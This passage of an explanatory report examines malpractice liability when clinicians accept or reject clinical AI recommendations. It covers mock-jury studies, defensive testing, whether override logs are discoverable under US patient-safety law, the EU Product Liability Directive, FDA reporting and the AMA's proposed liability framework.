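Participants in these experiments spent a few minutes on a short description and answered alone, without hearing from experts. Real jurors hear witnesses for days and argue with each other before they decide. In an American malpractice trial, each side usually brings its own medical expert, and one of them might explain why a careful radiologist could reject the AI's flag.

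Discussion among jurors could make the effect of AI larger or smaller. Suppose 12 jurors are chosen at random, each with the same chance of siding with the patient as in the brain-bleed case. About 56% of such juries would start with a majority for the patient if no AI was used, compared with about 92% if the radiologist had rejected a correct AI flag. If the initial majority usually prevailed, a 17-point difference between individuals would become a 36-point difference between juries, though a persuasive expert could reduce it.

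More realistic experiments are possible. *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006) describes sending 1,000 adults eligible for jury service a DVD of a lifelike malpractice trial. There were eight versions, which differed in, for example, whether the doctor had used a diagnostic scoring aid. A similar film about a current AI product, followed by a group discussion, would be a much better test than a page of text.

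None of the AI experiments varied whether the doctor had written down a reason for disagreeing, so they can't show whether Dr A's extra line would protect her. An older study of prostate-cancer screening comes closer to testing this. According to *Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?*, Barry and colleagues asked focus groups to act as jurors in a case about a patient who had not been screened. In the groups where the doctor's notes recorded no discussion of the test's risks and benefits, 83% of participants found that the doctor had fallen below the standard of care. One said, "Not documented, not done." Jurors might well take the same view of a doctor who says she considered an alert but didn't record it.

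The participants in these experiments were American, except in the German samples. All the medical AI cases ended in harm, because patients seldom sue otherwise. Doctors often rightly reject false alarms, but those decisions never reach a jury. The experiments therefore can't show whether using AI raises or lowers a doctor's overall risk, which depends on the number of injuries as well as on how jurors react to each one.

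In a hypothetical example, a radiologist without AI misses ten brain bleeds over several years, and every patient sues. At a loss rate of 56.3%, she would lose between five and six cases on average. With AI she misses only six, three that the software flagged and three that it also missed. At loss rates of 72.9% for the flagged bleeds and 50% for the others, she would lose between three and four. A missed bleed is harder to defend when she rejected a flag, but she is still better off with the software because she harms fewer patients.

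### Extra tests as a way to avoid disagreeing

In Penn State's account of the Nature Health study, Baird predicts that radiologists who fear the penalty for disagreeing with AI may order another test whenever the software flags something. They have a strong incentive not to disagree, because a disagreement that proves wrong "will be used against you". The follow-up tests would cause patients anxiety and discomfort and raise healthcare costs for everyone.

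The German screening figures give a rough idea of how many extra tests doctors might order out of fear. When radiologists accepted a safety-net warning, the programme made fewer than three recalls for each cancer it found. If the rough guess of 20 later cancers among the women with the 1,156 rejected warnings is right, recalling all of those women would have meant nearly 60 recalls for each such cancer. Some patients would still benefit from the extra tests.

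Doctors say that fear of lawsuits affects their decisions. In *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of emergency physicians in Türkiye, 76.6% said they had reconsidered at least one medical decision because of a possible lawsuit. The figure was 83% among those with a colleague who had been sued and 54% among the others. The survey wasn't about AI, and reconsidering a decision doesn't necessarily mean ordering a needless test.

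Liability may push doctors away from AI or towards it, depending on how high it is. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), a mathematical model of doctors and AI companies, predicts that moderate liability can make doctors use AI too little, because they worry about being held responsible. High liability can make them use it too much, because the company then has more reason to invest in accuracy, and the more accurate product attracts doctors even where they would do better without it. The mock-jury experiments can't test this theoretical result because they begin after the doctor has used the AI.

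Defensive testing would also distort a hospital's records. If a radiologist thinks a flag is false but orders a follow-up scan to be safe, the log may show that she accepted the software's advice even though she disagreed with it.

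## Whether disagreement logs are protected safety data or evidence in court

To learn why its sepsis model makes mistakes, a hospital needs doctors to write down their doubts, including embarrassing ones. If a patient is harmed, the family needs the same comments to find out what went wrong. Doctors will probably write less if they expect a lawyer to read it. American law addresses this conflict by protecting some safety records from disclosure, but the protection depends on why the hospital created a record and where it keeps it. One copy of a doctor's comment can therefore be protected while another is discoverable, meaning the other side in a lawsuit can demand it.

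### What the Patient Safety Act protects

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can choose to share reports of errors with a patient safety organisation (PSO), an outside body on a federal list that studies such reports and recommends improvements. In return, the reports stay out of court. Congress wanted healthcare providers to be "able to discuss errors openly and learn from them".

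The Act's term for protected material is "patient safety work product". The U.S. Code defines it as:

- reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a PSO and actually sends to it
- material that a PSO develops in its own safety work
- anything that reveals the deliberations or analysis of the hospital's patient safety evaluation system, which is its process for collecting and studying information for a PSO

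A patient's lawyer generally can't demand this material, and neither a civil court nor a medical disciplinary board can admit it as evidence.

Congress excluded patient records, bills and "any other original patient or provider record" from the protection. It also excluded information that a hospital keeps separately from its evaluation system, even if the hospital later sends a copy to a PSO. Without that exclusion, a hospital could shield an incriminating chart by sending a copy to a PSO.

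### One comment on two routes

Suppose the man on the surgical ward did have sepsis and dies. When Dr A dismissed the alert at 02:31, she typed "pain, recent steroid" in the comment box, and the record system stored it like any other comment. The next day, a safety nurse opens a case in the hospital's evaluation system, copies in the comment and asks Dr A for her account. Dr A writes, "The score has been odd all week, so I had stopped taking it seriously." The nurse adds her analysis, and the hospital sends the file to its PSO.

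| Material | Where it is | Can the family's lawyer demand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dr A's progress note | Patient record | Yes |
| The dismissal and the comment | Record system's log | Probably |
| The same comment, if the hospital sends feedback to the model's maker | Maker's servers | Probably |
| A copy of the comment | PSO file | Not from that file, but the original is elsewhere |
| Dr A's account to the nurse | PSO file | Probably not |
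| The nurse's analysis | PSO file | Probably not |

The protected file contains the sentence that would be most useful to the model's maintainers, which is also the most damaging to Dr A. But the Act doesn't protect the underlying facts, so the lawyer can still ask her under oath what she thought of the score that night, and she has to answer truthfully.

A hospital might try to protect the original comment too, by sending entries from the comment box only to the evaluation system. It is unclear whether a court would accept this. The comment would also be less useful, because the physician who takes over in the morning couldn't read it.

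### Records that the law requires

Most of the court disputes are about records that serve more than one purpose. BayCare, a Florida hospital group, dismissed the surgeon Tara Loux after she made surgical errors. She sued for discrimination and asked for its files on doctors who had also made errors but kept their jobs. BayCare used the files for its own peer review and risk management as well as for deciding what to report to a PSO, so the trial judge ordered their release. A federal appeals court held in *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc* (Judge Brasher, 2024) that the Act doesn't require a "sole purpose" for records to be protected, and sent the question back to the trial judge.

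By that reasoning, a hospital could use its analysis of overrides to fix an alert without losing the protection. But the protection can also hurt a doctor. If a hospital dismissed Dr A for ignoring the sepsis alert, her best argument might be that her colleagues ignored it too, and she might not be able to get the analysis that showed this.

Records that a state requires are harder to protect. In *Baptist Healthcare System v. Kitchen*, decided in December 2025, the Kentucky Supreme Court considered whether a hospital had to produce its records about a patient's fall. The hospital had written an incident report and a root cause analysis, which is a formal investigation of why the fall happened. The trial judge ordered it to produce the report and the parts of the analysis that would normally appear in reports to the state. According to the legal database Casemine, the Supreme Court protected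 the whole analysis, including its factual parts. It didn't protect the incident report, because the hospital had written it to comply with state rules on tracking incidents, and sending a copy to a patient safety organization (PSO) didn't change that.

The Florida Supreme Court had taken a similar view of records required by state law, and added that patients have a right to them under the state constitution. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) asked the US Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, but the court declined to hear the case. BayCare avoided this problem by writing its compulsory reports separately and keeping them outside its event database.

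If a state required hospitals to log every override of AI recommendations, reviewers would get a much more complete log, but courts that reason as Kentucky's did would probably let patients' lawyers have it. A hospital would do best to keep the bare log separate from its analysis, and accept that only the analysis is protected.

Hospitals also lose the protection through poor procedure. In a 2020 Pennsylvania case that the law firm Carlton Fields describes, the court rejected a hospital's claim of privilege over an event report. The hospital had stored the report in a system connected with its PSO but hadn't shown that it sent the report to the PSO. In May 2026, Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division’s First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* reported that the first New York appeals court to rule on the federal protection had ordered disclosure.

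State laws sometimes fill the gap. Iowa's highest court protected a hospital's incident report under a state peer review law, according to Henry's *Iowa’s highest court says error-reporting document is confidential*. Pennsylvania's protection is narrower because a patient safety committee must have reviewed the particular incident, according to Weber Gallagher's *Pennsylvania Superior Court Affirms PSQIA Privilege Limits MCARE Protection in Boyle Decision*. Few overrides would meet that test, since no committee reviews thousands of dismissed alerts one by one.

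The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, has supported hospitals in several of these disputes. *Court should respect privilege tied to Quality Related Event report* objects to an Illinois judge's order to release a safety report, partly because staff wrote it on the day of the incident. An override comment is even more immediate, so the judge's reasoning would leave it open to disclosure too. In *Confidential patient safety information threatened in Florida court case*, the AMA also argued that giving lawyers access could stifle the sharing of safety information. That prediction is plausible but unproven, and physicians still file a very small fraction of incident reports even after two decades of federal protection.

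### Getting hold of the audit log

The audit log shows that Dr A dismissed the alert after eleven seconds, and nothing she tells the safety team changes that record. The log is one of the hospital's original records, so the Act is a weak basis for withholding it. Courts decide whether the hospital must produce the log mainly by considering whether it is relevant and whether the request is reasonable.

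New York courts have issued several rulings on disclosing audit trails. In *Harms v. Lewis*, an appeals court upheld an order to disclose them, explaining that patients can have them if they raise legitimate questions about whether a provider withheld or altered part of the record. In *Banker v. Scherl*, a New York Supreme Court trial judge refused to excuse the doctors from producing audit trails and related data about their electronic files.

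In one New York State case, the judge at first declined to require an audit trail, even though the records the patient's side obtained before suing included office visits that were missing from the version produced later. By February 2026, however, the court had issued a subpoena to CureMD, which made the record software but wasn't a party to the lawsuit, according to a later ruling. The company that runs a sepsis model could likewise receive a subpoena for its feedback data.

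Suspected tampering is not the issue in most disputes about AI. Dr A's patient's family may accept that her note is genuine and want to know only whether she read the alert. A ruling of the New York Supreme Court (2025) cites an earlier case that helps them more, in which the patient had to show that part of the audit trail was reasonably likely to yield relevant evidence. If Dr A testified that she never saw the alert, the log would clearly meet that test.

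The law is less settled in Oklahoma, which has no appellate ruling or specific statute on the question, so trial judges decide case by case, according to the Oklahoma Bar Journal (2025). The journal notes that a log can also confirm a clinician's memory of events. In Dr A's case, it would show that the alert did not reach her screen until 02:31.

A log can also be incomplete or hard to read. LawFuel's *Beyond the Hospital* says the log for a single admission can exceed a million rows. In a case before the Illinois Appellate Court (2025), the patient's expert believed the hospital, Loyola, had produced a filtered version of the log, which Loyola denied. The trial judge allowed an inspection. The American Association for Justice, which represents patients' lawyers, advises its members to get the software manual and question a hospital representative under oath about how the hospital keeps and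 retrieves its logs.

Clinical AI tools often open patient records through an account shared by all their users, according to *AMA AI Liability Shift Exposes EHR Logging Deficits* (Yesil, 2026). When they do, the hospital's log may show that the software read the patient's data but not which clinician asked it to. Yesil, a physician who runs a health-AI company, gives no figures for how common shared accounts are.

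Patients' lawyers may also want to test the model itself, for example by asking what score it would have given if its inputs had included the steroid. Bricker Graydon's *Kentucky court allows on-site inspection of electronic medical records in malpractice case* describes a ruling that suggests a judge might refuse. The court let the patient's side inspect the hospital's record system but not create a hypothetical test patient, because a lawsuit's fact-finding stage is for learning facts that already exist. A hospital could make the same objection to rerunning a sepsis model with changed inputs. Saving the original inputs and the model's version would then be even more important.

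### Lawsuits about AI output

No published American ruling yet appears to address whether a patient can obtain a log of a clinician's disagreement with AI, but courts have dealt with medical software in other ways. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death after the use of a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A developer with such a clause has an interest in a log that shows the doctor made the decision.

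In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a federal case in Minnesota, families allege that an insurer relied on an algorithm called nH Predict to end payment for nursing care. They put its error rate above 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. UnitedHealth says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. In 2025, the judge let claims for breach of contract go ahead and dismissed several others.

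The families cite a record of human disagreement as evidence that software is faulty, but they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If 10,000 patients received denials and 20 appealed, 18 reversals would give a 90% reversal rate. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so a court could infer almost nothing from that rate about the other 9,980. A lawyer or jury with a hospital's override log could also wrongly generalize from the disputed cases. A random sample of accepted and overridden outputs would be much better evidence, if the hospital has one and the court can see it.

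### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's approach puts more pressure on the software's maker to disclose its files. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker has to compensate people injured by its defective product even if the maker wasn't careless. Products sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules.

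The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, which would be difficult with a trained model. The directive helps in two stages. First, if a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form.

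Second, the court presumes certain things unless the maker disproves them:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The maker fails to disclose the relevant evidence |
| The product was defective | It broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| The product was defective | It obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use |
| The defect caused the harm | The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect |
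| The product was defective, the defect caused the harm, or both | Proof is excessively difficult, particularly for technical reasons, and the claimant shows that the point is likely |

Suppose a sepsis model gives a reassuring score of 0.20 to a patient who is dying of sepsis, and her doctor relies on it. Over the previous months, thirty physicians have sent the maker comments saying that the score is unreliable after steroids. If the family has evidence, such as an expert's opinion that the patient's results should have raised the score, the court can order the maker to hand over those comments. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective.

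Clinicians' disagreement then becomes evidence against the company, which may make the company less willing to collect comments. A maker that collected no data would have none to disclose, but a court could presume its product defective if a law required the product to keep logs. This is because the directive's preamble gives a product without legally required logging as an example of one that breaks a safety rule. The AI Act's logging duties could have this effect once they apply.

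The AI Act's minimum retention period is six months, but a claim under the directive can begin up to ten years after the product went on the market, or up to 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The maker's duty to disclose covers only evidence it still has.

The directive would also make it harder for a maker to rely on a contract like the one in Alabama, because it doesn't let a company exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. If a defect and a doctor's mistake together cause the harm, the maker is still fully liable to the patient, but may try to recover some of the money from others.

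None of this would help the family of Dr A's patient much, because the alert was right and Dr A rejected it. The family would have to sue the hospital or the doctor for negligence under national law. National law also decides whether they could obtain the hospital's logs if the hospital isn't a party to the product claim.

### Where hospitals can report AI errors

Lawsuits uncover faults only after someone has been harmed. A hospital that notices a faulty model earlier can report it to its patient safety organization (PSO), which may link the report to those from other hospitals. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, recommended such reporting in their guidance on responsible AI use. One of the guidance's seven elements is voluntary, "blinded" reporting of AI safety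 events, in which reports omit details that identify the people involved. The guidance isn't binding, and there appears to be no public count of the AI events that PSOs receive.

If the software is a medical device, the hospital may also have to report to its maker and the FDA. American hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused or contributed to, and must tell the maker about serious injuries. They can report malfunctions that harmed nobody, but don't have to. So when a doctor rejects a wrong alert in time to protect the patient, nobody has to report it, even though the report would be useful safety data.

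These device reports have their own legal protection. Parties to a private lawsuit generally can't use a hospital's report to the FDA as evidence unless whoever made it knew it was false. The FDA still publishes many device reports with identifying details removed, so other hospitals can learn about a fault.

The FDA has received few reports about AI. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found 266 safety events involving devices with machine learning in reports from 2015 to October 2021, or about three a month across the whole database. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% involved the way people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to end in harm. The count will have grown since 2021, because hospitals now use far more AI. It can't show how often AI fails, because nobody knows how many failures go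 unreported.

The reporting form may be part of the problem, because device reports mostly cover one event at a time. A hospital can easily describe a broken pump this way, but one wrong sepsis score doesn't show that a model is faulty. A monthly summary of error rates by model version would suit AI better.

### Who should pay when AI contributes to harm

The AMA wants doctors to bear less of the liability for clinical AI. On 29 October 2026, it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. It argues that doctors shouldn't be left to protect patients from AI's errors, because they don't control much of how AI is built and used (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can make a hospital or practice cover the software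 company's legal losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to carry this out. Bettelheim reports that the laws would protect physicians from liability when they use AI as intended and it injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

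The argument for this is strongest where the doctor can't check the AI. One of the AMA's examples is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way to verify. It seems unfair to hold her liable for that error, and doing so wouldn't improve the software. Unlike her, the company and the hospital can test the model on thousands of patients.

But the proposed protection could make following AI advice the safest choice for physicians, if it covers those who follow a bad recommendation but not those who reject a good one. Mock jurors are already harsher on radiologists who reject correct AI findings. A law that rewarded acceptance would add to automation bias. To avoid this, a legislature could protect any reasonable, documented response to AI advice, whether the physician accepted or rejected it.

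The proposal would also increase the need for the logs that doctors worry about. To show that she used a tool as intended, a physician would need a record of what it displayed and what she did. A court dividing blame among her, the hospital and the developer would need to know the model's version, the data it received and whether earlier users had complained.

Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI in devices and to avoid monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring, because a hospital may struggle to find flaws in a model it can't inspect. Each group's point about its own limits is reasonable, but if every group got its way, nobody would be clearly responsible for reading the overrides.

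Patients could be worse off too. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen says they may struggle to get information about how an AI product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design, or to prove that the AI caused the harm. Medical Brief reports that each defendant may also blame the others. If a law removed the physician as a defendant, a family could be left with only the product claim, which is the hardest to prove. American makers can sometimes defeat such claims by arguing that federal approval of a device overrides state law, although this defence is weaker for the many AI devices cleared through the FDA's simpler process. The AMA's insurance requirement would ensure that a company could pay, but would not help the family prove its case.

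Compensating patients without deciding who was at fault could resolve the conflict. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* includes special no-fault systems among its policy options. Under such a system, Dr A would have less reason to hide her doubts about the score, and the family would have less need to use them against her. But the system would need funding, and somebody would still have to decide whether the AI or the illness caused the harm.

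### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

The British researchers Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) named the doctors' complaint in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence*. They argue that a clinician can absorb legal liability the way a heat sink draws heat away from a machine's other parts. Usually, the AI makes a recommendation and the clinician accepts or rejects it. This reduces her role to checking the software, but she remains legally accountable for the decision without understanding or controlling how the software reached its advice.

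They propose changing how AI is used as well as the law, for example by designing it to help clinicians and patients decide together instead of issuing a recommendation for approval. That would also change what gets logged. If the sepsis software showed Dr A which results were abnormal and how they had changed, without proposing antibiotics, she would have no recommendation to override.

Castro similarly argues that accountability for an AI-written note passes to whoever signs it. The licence agreement in Alabama shows how a contract can help shift accountability in this way. Even so, there are too few judgments to tell whether doctors are absorbing AI companies' liability. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

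The argument also applies differently in an English hospital, where the NHS trust is normally the defendant and pays the compensation. Doctors there face less financial risk than many American doctors, but their employer or the General Medical Council may still investigate them, and they may be distressed at having harmed a patient.

### The first English claims

English courts may soon have to consider such cases. In September 2026, Sokol described the first English claims that name AI as a possible factor. The claims are at an early stage and have not established that AI contributed to the harm. To get further, the claimants would need to know what the software produced, whether the clinician saw it and how she responded. A hospital that kept only the approved report might be unable to tell them.

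The EU's new directive doesn't apply in England, so it won't help these claimants. English product liability still rests on a 1987 Act, and it is unsettled whether software on its own counts as a product under it. Negligence claims against the NHS are therefore the more obvious route.

England also has no general equivalent of the American protection for reports to a PSO. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the House of Lords ordered a railway to disclose its internal report on a fatal collision. The railway had written the report both to prevent further accidents and to prepare for litigation, and the judges held that it could stay secret only if litigation was the dominant purpose. Since 2023, the national Health Services Safety Investigations Body has been able to keep most of what witnesses tell it confidential, but it investigates only selected cases. If Dr A worked in an English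 hospital and told its safety nurse that she had stopped taking the score seriously, the family's lawyer could probably obtain her statement, because the hospital had asked for it to improve safety rather than to prepare for litigation.
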